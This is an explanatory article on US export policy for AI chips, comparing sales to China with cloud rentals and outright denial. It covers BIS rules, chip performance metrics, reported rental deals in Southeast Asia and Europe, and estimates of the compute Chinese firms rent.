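# Renting Cloud Compute to China versus Selling It AI Chips

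## Selling a chip and renting its computing power

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. AI developers run thousands of them in data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the stronger chips to China, and for most of that time its default has been to refuse one. A Chinese company that wants the computing power can instead pay the owner of a data center in a place like Malaysia or Virginia to use the chips over the internet while they stay in the data center.

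The United States can let Chinese firms buy AI chips, let them rent access to the chips, or refuse both, a policy of denial. Some analysts prefer renting to selling because a supplier can cut off renters, measure their usage and perhaps detect its purpose, and because renters continue to depend on American infrastructure. Others reply that a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, and that nobody can take the model back afterwards. Much of this disagreement is about what each kind of deal gives the Chinese firm.

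### What the buyer gets and what the renter gets

A buyer gets hardware, often servers with eight chips in each. Once the servers are in the buyer's building, the buyer decides what runs on them, when and for whom, for as long as the chips work, which is normally several years. It can also resell them, pass them to a subsidiary or rent them out. The supplier is no longer involved. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Nvidia has written software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in. Nvidia stresses that the software is not a "kill switch" that would let it disable a chip.

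A government that regrets selling chips can block future shipments but can do little about the chips already delivered. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that data centers in China could no longer import the controlled chips but still had those that had arrived before October 2022, plus whatever smugglers brought in.

A chip buyer pays up front, has to find the electricity and the engineers, and ends up with aging hardware. Tang and Tran think owning the chips can still be cheaper and more predictable than renting, and it leaves the buyer less exposed to a sudden change of policy.

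A renter gets time on a machine that a cloud provider controls. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour. Cloud providers include hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that rent out mainly AI chips. The legal term for renting is remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it.

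To rent a few chips, a customer typically opens an account with a name, a contact address and a means of payment, then chooses the type of chip, the number and the location. The provider's software reserves the machines and issues a network address and login keys, which work as well from China as from the United States. The customer copies its data and programs onto the machines and starts the job. While the job runs, the provider records the hours for billing. The job writes its results to a disk in the same data center. The customer downloads them, deletes its files and gives up the machines, which another customer may be using within an hour. A large customer instead negotiates a contract for a reserved block of chips, often for a year or more, but data moves to and from the chips in the same way.

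The provider owns the machines throughout and can lock the customer out at any point in that sequence. This is called revocation, whether the provider does it by choice or on a government's order. The harm to the customer depends on what it was using the machines for.

*Training* produces a model. The chips process a large amount of text or other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. The customer then downloads those numbers, called the *model weights*. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. *Inference* runs a finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes very little computation, but a popular service has to answer requests constantly, so the company behind it needs chips for as long as the service exists. A provider that cuts off a training customer the day after the download stops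 only the next model, but cutting off a customer that runs inference shuts down a live service, at least until the customer finds other chips to run the model on.

Renting chips also differs from subscribing to an American company's chatbot. A subscriber sends questions and receives answers, while the company keeps the model's weights and decides what the model will do. A firm that rents chips can run whatever it likes on them, including its own model.

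### Counting compute

*Compute* is computing power for AI. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations, and can convert between them. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour. A thousand H100s running for thirty days supply 720,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs fall well short of this theoretical maximum.

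US export rules needed a yardstick for a single chip, and the one they use is *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

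TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. This step makes up most of an AI model's computation. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. BIS gives the example of its control threshold, a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

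The H100 can perform up to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that already includes the factor of 2. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The 16-bit rate gives the same result (989 × 16). If the results for different bit lengths differ, BIS uses the highest.

NVIDIA's listed figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, is for "sparse" arithmetic, in which enough of the entries are zero for the chip to skip half the work. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips nothing, so using NVIDIA's figure would give twice the correct TPP.

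Data centers hold chips of different ages and makes, so analysts usually add them up in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same performance. If performance is measured by TPP, a chip that just reaches the 4,800 threshold counts as about 0.3 of an H100. This measure is somewhat crude because it leaves out memory. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as exactly one H100. Yet it will often serve a large model faster, because the processor spends much of its time during inference waiting for data from memory.

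### How the law came to separate the two

The legal treatment of renting computing power predates the controls on AI chips. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the export rules applied to cloud computing, then a young business in which customers stored data or ran programs on someone else's computers. BIS (2009) replied in January that providing computing capacity is a service and falls outside the rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask a customer's nationality, and did not count as the exporter of whatever the customer produced. Responsibility would ordinarily fall on the customer, who benefits from sending the results abroad, but under the rules a customer outside the United States cannot be the "exporter" either.

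BIS kept some limits. A US provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly help with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions still apply, and handing over nonpublic software or manuals can itself be an export. But the company had told BIS that a provider cannot see what application its customer runs, so a limit that depends on the provider's knowledge was never likely to restrict much.

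Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back, and no software leaves the country. The bureau acknowledged that technology might leave in the process, which matters little for an office program but more when the user gets back a trained model.

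The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the chip controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and computers containing them. BIS gave its reasons again a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that China's government wanted these chips to build AI models that would help it surpass the American military, and that the models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. These concerns are about how people use computing power, but the controls applied to goods crossing a border.

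The 2023 rule tightened the controls. It kept the performance threshold from 2022 in a simpler form, a TPP of 4,800 or more, and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, explains the density test as a guard against buyers who would combine many small chips to match one large restricted chip. BIS also began to consider who owned the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a license even to take delivery in a third country, for example at its own data center in Malaysia.

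None of this applied to renting. CSET had explained the gap earlier in 2023. The controls covered the physical movement of chips but not services that used them. A Chinese cloud company could even buy controlled chips for a data center in Virginia, because a delivery inside the United States is not an export. CSET identified one legal authority that could be used to restrict renting, BIS's power to limit what "U.S. persons" do anywhere in the world, but advised against using it at the time. Foreign providers could avoid such a restriction by taking Americans off their China sales teams, and no rule required providers to collect the customer information needed for enforcement.

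Policy on sales then reversed more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy had been the H20, a weakened model made for the Chinese market. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and in August agreed to license them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

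In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to a list of conditions. The policy sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a separate limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. They cite another that the policy would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, did not qualify for case-by-case review.

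The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring cloud computing under the export control statute, but it was not law as of February 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would require a license, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that November. In that rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster's lawyers call contestable. Under the agency's published opinions, however, an ordinary commercial rental had needed no license.

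The rules produced odd results. If a Shanghai company applied for B200s in the spring of 2026, BIS would presumptively deny the application, whether the chips were going to China or to the company's own data center in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company owned the data center next door and had filled it with B200s, the Shanghai company could rent all of them without a license. The results for the H200 were stranger still, because BIS would now consider an application to ship that chip to Shanghai but would still presumptively deny one for the same company's site in Malaysia.

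## The argument for renting rather than selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that the United States should make use of the rental gap, which critics called a loophole, and that remote access was a better way to meet Chinese demand than selling chips. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both research computing policy, published it that August, days after President Trump announced the revenue-sharing deal on H20 sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Egan helps run the technology program, republished it.

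### Five premises

The full argument runs as follows.

1. The supplier can shut off a renter at any stage, if relations worsen or a threat appears. Sold chips are "gone forever."
2. The supplier can meter use, because it bills by the chip-hour and so already knows how much each customer consumes.
3. The supplier can check and watch its customers. Know-your-customer checks (KYC), a provider's duty to establish who its customer is, who owns it and who uses the service, can turn up links to the Chinese military. Renters also find it harder to pass on their access than buyers do to resell a chip.
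4. Every renewal is an occasion to bargain, whereas owners replace their chips only every three to four years.
5. American companies earn money twice, once when a cloud provider buys the chip and again when it rents the chip out.

The metering premise comes from an earlier and longer version of the case, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS by Heim and Egan (2023). It compares how well each arrangement lets a government choose which countries get access, choose who the users are, control what they do, and change its mind later. A government has little control over a sold chip beyond its first destination, but renting gives it some ability to do all four. The provider would still learn about a user's purpose mainly from the volume of computing, because customers can declare a purpose but Heim and Egan concede that providers would struggle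 to verify it.

Later work supports the claims about sold chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), end-use checks consist mainly of screening before the sale to see whether the buyer's stated purpose fits its actual business. In TaiwanPlus' *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), Egan called it "virtually impossible" to prevent military use of advanced chips. The claims about rented chips are harder to establish because they depend on how providers behave and what the law requires of them.

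The extra revenue from renting is easy to overstate. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 and a cloud provider collects $60,000 in rent over the chip's life. The provider pays Nvidia out of that rent, so Chinese customers have paid American companies $60,000 in total, not $90,000. A direct sale would have brought in $30,000. The provider has to cover the building, electricity and staff out of the extra $30,000 before it makes a profit, and if a Malaysian company owns the data center, the extra money goes to Malaysia.

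It is also unclear who gains from the bargaining. The customer negotiates a renewal with a cloud provider, and the provider wants to sign. Washington has a say only if the law gives it one, for instance through a license that expires. The contracts can also be long. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Those customers will renew less often than chip owners replace their chips.

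### Better than what?

Even with those corrections, renting looks better than selling from Washington's point of view if both involve the same number of the same chips. This conclusion does not extend to the comparison between renting and denying China access altogether.

| | Sale | Rental | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Chinese firm gets | Chips, for their working life | Chip-hours, for the length of the contract | Neither; it falls back on Chinese chips, old stock and smuggled chips |
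| What Washington can do if it changes its mind | Stop later shipments | Stop the remaining chip-hours | Begin to allow sales or rentals |
| What Washington can learn about use | Little after delivery | Customers' identities and volumes, if providers check and report them | Little, with no lawful customers to observe |
| When it can bargain | At each new purchase | At each renewal, if the law gives it a say | Whenever it offers to lift the ban |
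| What American companies earn | The price of the chip | The rent, if the provider is American; otherwise the price of the chip | Nothing from China, though they may sell the same chips elsewhere |
| What nobody can take back | The chips, and the models trained on them | The models | Nothing new |

"Rent, don't sell" can mean that renting is better than selling, that renting is better than denying China both, or that the United States should allow renting alongside restricted sales. People who accept one of these claims often come to assume another.

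Part of the confusion is that the effect of renting rather than selling depends on the policy already in place. When the RAND commentary appeared, Chinese firms could already rent chips far stronger than the H20 without a license. Following its advice would have meant withholding the H20 and leaving the rental market alone, which would have left Chinese firms with less compute. If a government already blocks both sales and rentals, following the same advice gives them more. The BIS rule of November 2026, which restricts remote access, moved the United States closer to blocking both.

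The chips available to rent also differed from those available to buy. Chinese firms could rent B200s but not buy them, and a large fleet of B200s might well do more for Chinese AI than a small shipment of H200s, even if the provider could easily switch the B200s off.

#### Renting compared with denial

Most of the premises support renting over selling, but not renting over denying China the compute altogether. Shut-offs, metering and customer checks all limit a danger that denial doesn't create. Customer checks aren't unique to renting either, because a ban on Chinese renters would also require providers to find out who their customers are.

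Revenue and bargaining value are arguments against denial, but weaker ones than they first appear. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that AI chip packaging factories and memory suppliers could not keep up with demand. If other customers would buy every chip Nvidia can make, refusing Chinese customers costs American companies little. Denial also has bargaining value. Tan notes that the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export rules.

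Anyone who prefers renting to denial therefore needs other evidence, and Heim and Egan offered some in 2023. They expected a blanket ban on renting to reduce American cloud providers' market share, give China more reason to develop its own chips, and send customers to less regulated countries. They advised BIS to keep large amounts of compute from organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign parties, and to leave other Chinese customers alone for the time being. They gave this advice partly because they judged that the models of 2023 had not yet shown serious national security risks, and partly because they were confident that the government could act quickly once a model did. Someone who agreed with them in 2023 could therefore reasonably want a ban now.

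Tan gives further reasons to leave rentals open. American law lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers who rent from those providers may reveal something about their progress. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and suspects that Chinese firms prefer data centers in third countries because the US government can collect less there. Tan also raises the risk of retaliation. China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, which American defense companies depend on, and it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the US widened its own controls.

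The United States can cut off the rental market only once, and if it does so early, it gives up the threat for a small gain. Waiting preserves the threat, but this is useful only if the government would act before Chinese developers had trained the models it was worried about.

Tan also reports the opposing argument that restricting a chip makes no sense if the same customer can still rent its computing power. American developers also stand to lose if rented chips help Chinese competitors match their models sooner and more cheaply. Tan is closer to this side and concludes that if the US government wants to keep restricting China's access to frontier AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form.

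#### Renting alongside restricted sales

A restricted sale differs from the open-ended sale that Egan and Heim criticized. According to CNAS (2026), the H200 policy of January 2026 caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number that customers have bought for use in the United States. A separate proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on these chips.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would instead let American companies sell only chips no better than those China can produce in commercial quantities. They would also cap the number sold so that the United States kept perhaps eight or nine times as much compute as China. They estimate that it now has 9 to 12 times as much.

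Renting complicates any such cap. Phillips-Robins and Tan count the chips located in each country, so a chip in Virginia counts as American whoever is using it. Suppose American data centers hold ten units of compute and Chinese ones hold one. A floor of 9 to 1 would allow sales of about 0.1 units to China. But if Chinese firms rented 0.2 units from the American data centers, they could use 1.2 units against 9.8, a ratio of about 8.2 to 1, even without any chip sales. To limit how much compute Chinese firms can use, a cap on sales would need to count rented compute too.

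Selling chips and renting out compute also weaken each other as sources of leverage. A firm with plenty of its own H200s can move work onto them if a cloud provider cuts it off. Hiscott supports the rental proposal, crediting it to Egan and Heim, but warns in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) that large sales without conditions would undermine the security benefits of renting. Tan describes the reverse problem, that a country whose firms can rent the best chips abroad has less reason to make concessions for permission to buy weaker ones. Separate arguments for selling and for renting therefore can't show that allowing both would work.

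### Those who would sell

The main argument for selling chips is that it makes Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack," as Fortune (2025) reported. The dependence supposedly comes from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Engineers who have learned CUDA and built their programs on it have a reason to choose Nvidia again. Nvidia also contends that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology.

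Two White House advisers, both quoted by Hiscott, make the point in terms of market share. Sriram Krishnan's formula is "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks warns that China is exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek's models, and that America will lose large parts of the world if its own products are harder to get. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a related argument, that denying China American chips will make it better at producing its own. Officials add that the risk is modest because the chips on offer are old. The administration reportedly aimed to sell chips about eighteen months behind the best.

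The arguments for selling chips to China are serious, but nearly all of them compare selling with denying China access altogether. A Chinese engineer who rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia writes the same CUDA code as one who owns the chip in Shanghai, so renting should create whatever loyalty to CUDA selling would. Renting also meets some of the demand that might otherwise go to Huawei.

Selling has a clearer advantage with customers who will not rent. A Chinese bank or ministry may refuse to send its data abroad, or Beijing may forbid it to do so. If Nvidia cannot sell to these customers, Huawei probably will, and will use the income to improve its chips. But they are also among the customers whose chip use Washington would most like to monitor.

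Egan disputes the theory that selling chips to China will keep it addicted to U.S. technology. In Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025), she and her co-authors argued that a chip is like a generator, because once the customer has it running, the manufacturer can't control what it powers and the customer can replace it. They compared lasting influence to that of a utility company, which controls supply and price, and so recommended renting. Chinese officials have also been open about their intentions. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying "the purpose of importing is to catch up better."

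### Those who would close both channels

Support for restricting rentals grew during 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), though a member could vote to give BIS authority over rentals without wanting it to refuse every one. The think tank IAPS takes a position like this. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the authority and calls for the Senate to widen the bill's definition of cloud services.

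Others want China to have less access to AI chips, whether it buys or rents them. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith called compute China's principal chokepoint in AI and complained that American policy had drifted away from exploiting it. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that Congress "prohibit" Chinese entities from accessing controlled chips through the cloud, arguing that remote access is functionally equivalent to an export.

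The committee's detailed proposals are milder than its heading. It wants to require licenses for rentals, which BIS could apply strictly or loosely. It also wants licenses for sales, with limits tied to China's own chip production, so that China could not import advanced chips for which it has no large-scale domestic substitute. Taken literally, the committee's position would permit some sales and no rentals, which reverses Egan and Heim's order of preference. If remote access is equivalent to an export, it is hard to see why renting should face harsher rules than selling.

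In June 2026, CNAS also reposted *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an essay from Issues in Science and Technology by a CNAS visiting fellow. The essay describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and how this came to light only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. It calls on Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act and to make providers verify their customers and report them to the government. It also warns that each day of continued Chinese access to American compute carries a risk.

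CNAS has published one piece that recommends renting chips to China and a later one that recommends stopping it, but they address different questions. Egan and Heim, who favored renting, were responding to a decision to sell the H20. The visiting fellow who wrote the later piece was discussing a bill on remote access and never compares renting with selling. A reader could agree with much of both by ranking denial first, renting second and selling last.

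Egan and Heim would probably not accept that ranking. In 2023 they opposed a blanket ban on renting, and in 2025 they presented renting as a way to keep America's edge in chips permanently. The Issues in Science and Technology essay seems to prefer denying China access. In practice the disagreement may be smaller than the rhetoric suggests, because both sides want customer checks and would refuse some customers. The essay would have providers turn away "entities of concern." Egan and Heim already agree if that means the military and its suppliers, but if it means every Chinese AI developer, the essay is in effect calling for a ban.

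### The capability nobody can recall

One objection to renting is that nobody can take back a trained model. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which they wanted customer checks to begin, would take about 48,000 H100s running for sixty days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The rent would be at least $350 million, and the customer would keep the model even if the provider cut off access after the sixty days.

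This is a good objection to renting, but it applies to selling as well. A buyer can train the same model on the same number of chips, and afterwards has both the model and the chips. The objection therefore gives no general reason to prefer selling, though it does reduce the advantage of renting. Suppose a chip lasts four years and the provider ends access after one. The renter has had a quarter of the computing power that a buyer would get. Withholding the other three quarters matters a lot if the concern is how fast Chinese AI advances over several years or how widely Chinese firms can deploy it, but much less if the concern is a single dangerous model that a firm could train within the first year.

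The objection counts more heavily against renting when a firm could rent the chips it needs but not buy them. At $25,000 or more apiece, 48,000 H100s would cost at least $1.2 billion, over three times the rent for the sixty-day run. A firm that could never raise that sum, or get a license for so many chips, might still be able to rent them for two months. Renting would then let more firms achieve an irreversible result, and sooner.

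The objection mainly favors denial, but only to the extent that denial prevents the training. Hiscott cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. At the upper end of that range, a developer with access to enough of them could train a model of this size without renting or lawfully buying any.

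## Who rents to Chinese firms, where, and how much

The argument for renting depends on Washington being able to find, question and give orders to the provider. It can do that with an American company that has a data center in Virginia, but few of the rentals journalists have uncovered involve such a company. In one reported deal, a British company rents chips in Norway to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In another, a Shanghai start-up uses a data center in Indonesia.

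### Four arrangements

The rentals fall into four groups, depending on who runs the machines and where they are.

| Arrangement | Who can switch off the service | Whose law applies | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US provider on US soil | The provider | American law | The provider, in the United States |
| US provider abroad | The provider; the host government can also close the site | American law for the company, local law for the site | The provider, perhaps on servers in the host country |
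| Foreign provider in a third country | The foreign provider; the host government can also close the site | Local law and the law of the provider's home country, plus US export rules on the chips | The foreign provider |
| Data center abroad that a Chinese firm in effect controls | The Chinese firm; a landlord or the host government can close the site | Local law, plus US export rules on the chips | The Chinese firm, or a company acting for it |

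The US government is best placed to regulate American providers operating on American soil. Officials can serve an order on the company, which has both the machines and the billing records. But at least until late 2026, they had no rule to enforce, because a chip delivered inside the country is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably rent inside the United States, but there is little public information about it.

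US law still binds an American provider that rents out machines abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data that a US company stores overseas. But the host government also has a say, and it may not share Washington's priorities. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments in particular to object to American restrictions that would cost them revenue.

The largest Chinese rental may be of this kind. In the first installment of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria treats a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with the American cloud company Oracle as the biggest unknown in the count. Zakaria lists it among clusters that Chinese entities have built abroad, which shows how hard these deals are to classify. If Oracle runs the machines, it can lock ByteDance out, but if ByteDance is the site's only customer, Oracle would then have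 to find a new tenant for an entire data center.

#### Foreign providers

Most of the deals with a published chip count involve non-American providers. Tan lists two such deals. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

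A third case shows how many countries one rental can involve. The Financial Times found that ByteDance was renting 2,304 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a London-based neocloud, and had supplied nearly 75 percent of Nscale's 2025 sales (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*). The customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). To learn who was using the chips, an American official would have had to ask Nscale and then find out who owned Spring.

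Nscale's agreements to lease compute to Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies total about $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) notes that this total comes from the Financial Times' unnamed sources. The agreements include about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Tencent in Indonesia. They are at different stages, so some of the capacity may not be running.

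The US government still has some leverage over foreign providers because they need American chips. Tan points out that BIS could attach conditions to the export licenses for chips sent to foreign data centers, including conditions on renting them out, though it had not done so in the past. Such conditions can apply only to shipments that need a license. The November 2026 rule puts the duty on the provider. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale must now get a US license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland.

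Chip suppliers can also put pressure on neoclouds, which cannot grow without new chips. A week before BIS announced the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. Later in November, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Neither measure lets Nvidia switch off chips it has already delivered.

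#### Chinese control behind a foreign name

A Chinese firm would need a license to put restricted chips in its own data center in Malaysia, so it has a reason to let somebody else own them. If that owner follows the Chinese firm's instructions, the firm that the controls are meant to restrict has the login keys and usage records, and nobody independent can cut off its access. The original delivery of the chips may also have been illegal, but an investigator would have to show that the Chinese firm directs the owner before anyone could act on it.

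Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is under similar suspicion. Tom's Hardware traces its formation in 2023 to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. In October 2025 the New York Times published an investigation into whether Megaspeed and related companies had smuggled restricted chips to China or given Chinese firms remote access to them. Megaspeed had allegedly spent about $2 billion on AI processors. A year later, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) still described the company as suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

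Smuggling was a crime, but a genuinely Singaporean company could generally rent to Chinese firms legally. If Megaspeed was under Chinese control, it may have needed a license even to receive the chips. Bridge Data Centers, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant. That is a weaker sanction than a cloud provider cutting off a customer, because a tenant that owns its servers can move them to another data center.

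Outsiders often cannot tell a foreign provider from a front. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A Chinese operator could own a building there, a local company could own the servers inside it, and a second Chinese firm could rent them. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries.

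In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the best American models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official then accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Without knowing who that party was, we can't tell whether Moonshot was an ordinary customer.

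### Why not rent in Virginia?

Tan's explanation is that Chinese firms want to avoid American intelligence collection, though Tan calls this only the most likely reason.

As of May 2026, BIS had more authority over American chips in Malaysia than over chips in Virginia, where its rules barely applied to renting. A Chinese company worried only about BIS would have had more reason to rent in the United States, so fear of export controls would not explain the pattern.

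Space may be part of the reason. A customer that wants thousands of new chips in one place needs a large site that nobody else has reserved, and American AI developers have already taken much of the capacity in the United States. Southeast Asia is building quickly, and Tan puts American hyperscalers' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. When Chinese companies began to fear new restrictions in November 2026, some contacted overseas data centers about reserving capacity, and smaller AI labs looked at Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that this account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

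The preference may also be weaker than it looks. Journalists can trace a new data center in Johor through shipments, loans and building permits, but when a Chinese customer opens an account with an American hyperscaler, there is almost no evidence of it outside the provider's own records.

### Estimates of the total

Four of the deals have both a named customer and a chip count: INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s and 6,000 GB300s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, and applying that ratio to all 25,604 chips gives about 64,000 H100-equivalents. Published estimates of the total start at roughly ten times that, so most of the computing power they include is at sites where the number of chips is uncertain or unknown.

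King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a range in May of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the compute China rents. The upper figure is an estimate of everything that anyone could rent, so Chinese firms could be renting that much only if the market had no other customers. King began with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips equal to about 20 million H100s went into use or on sale between 2022 and the end of 2025. King removed sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million, and then subtracted the 5 million or so that American frontier AI labs were using, which left 11 million. After looking more closely at the smaller buyers, King lowered the figure to 9 million.

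King's lower figure comes from journalists' reports of what Chinese companies rent. King thinks the true number is probably close to that figure if the reports are accurate. The range is so wide because its two ends measure different things, and the 9 million figure is weak evidence of what Chinese firms use.

Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk is 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds up the results, and repeats this many thousands of times. Zakaria gave each known project its own range, which was narrow for INF Tech because its chip count is known. The other ranges covered the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Zakaria then applied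 a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

That multiplier is a guess, and running the simulation more times does not improve it. Zakaria's similar simulation of chip smuggling shows how much one news story can change an estimate. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after reports of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The similarity between King's and ChinaTalk's numbers for renting adds little confidence, because both relied heavily on press reports of the same deals.

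It seems that Chinese firms can use much of this rented computing power for large-scale training. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers, but the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another, inside the data center. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on chips rented outside China.

#### Why nobody has a better number

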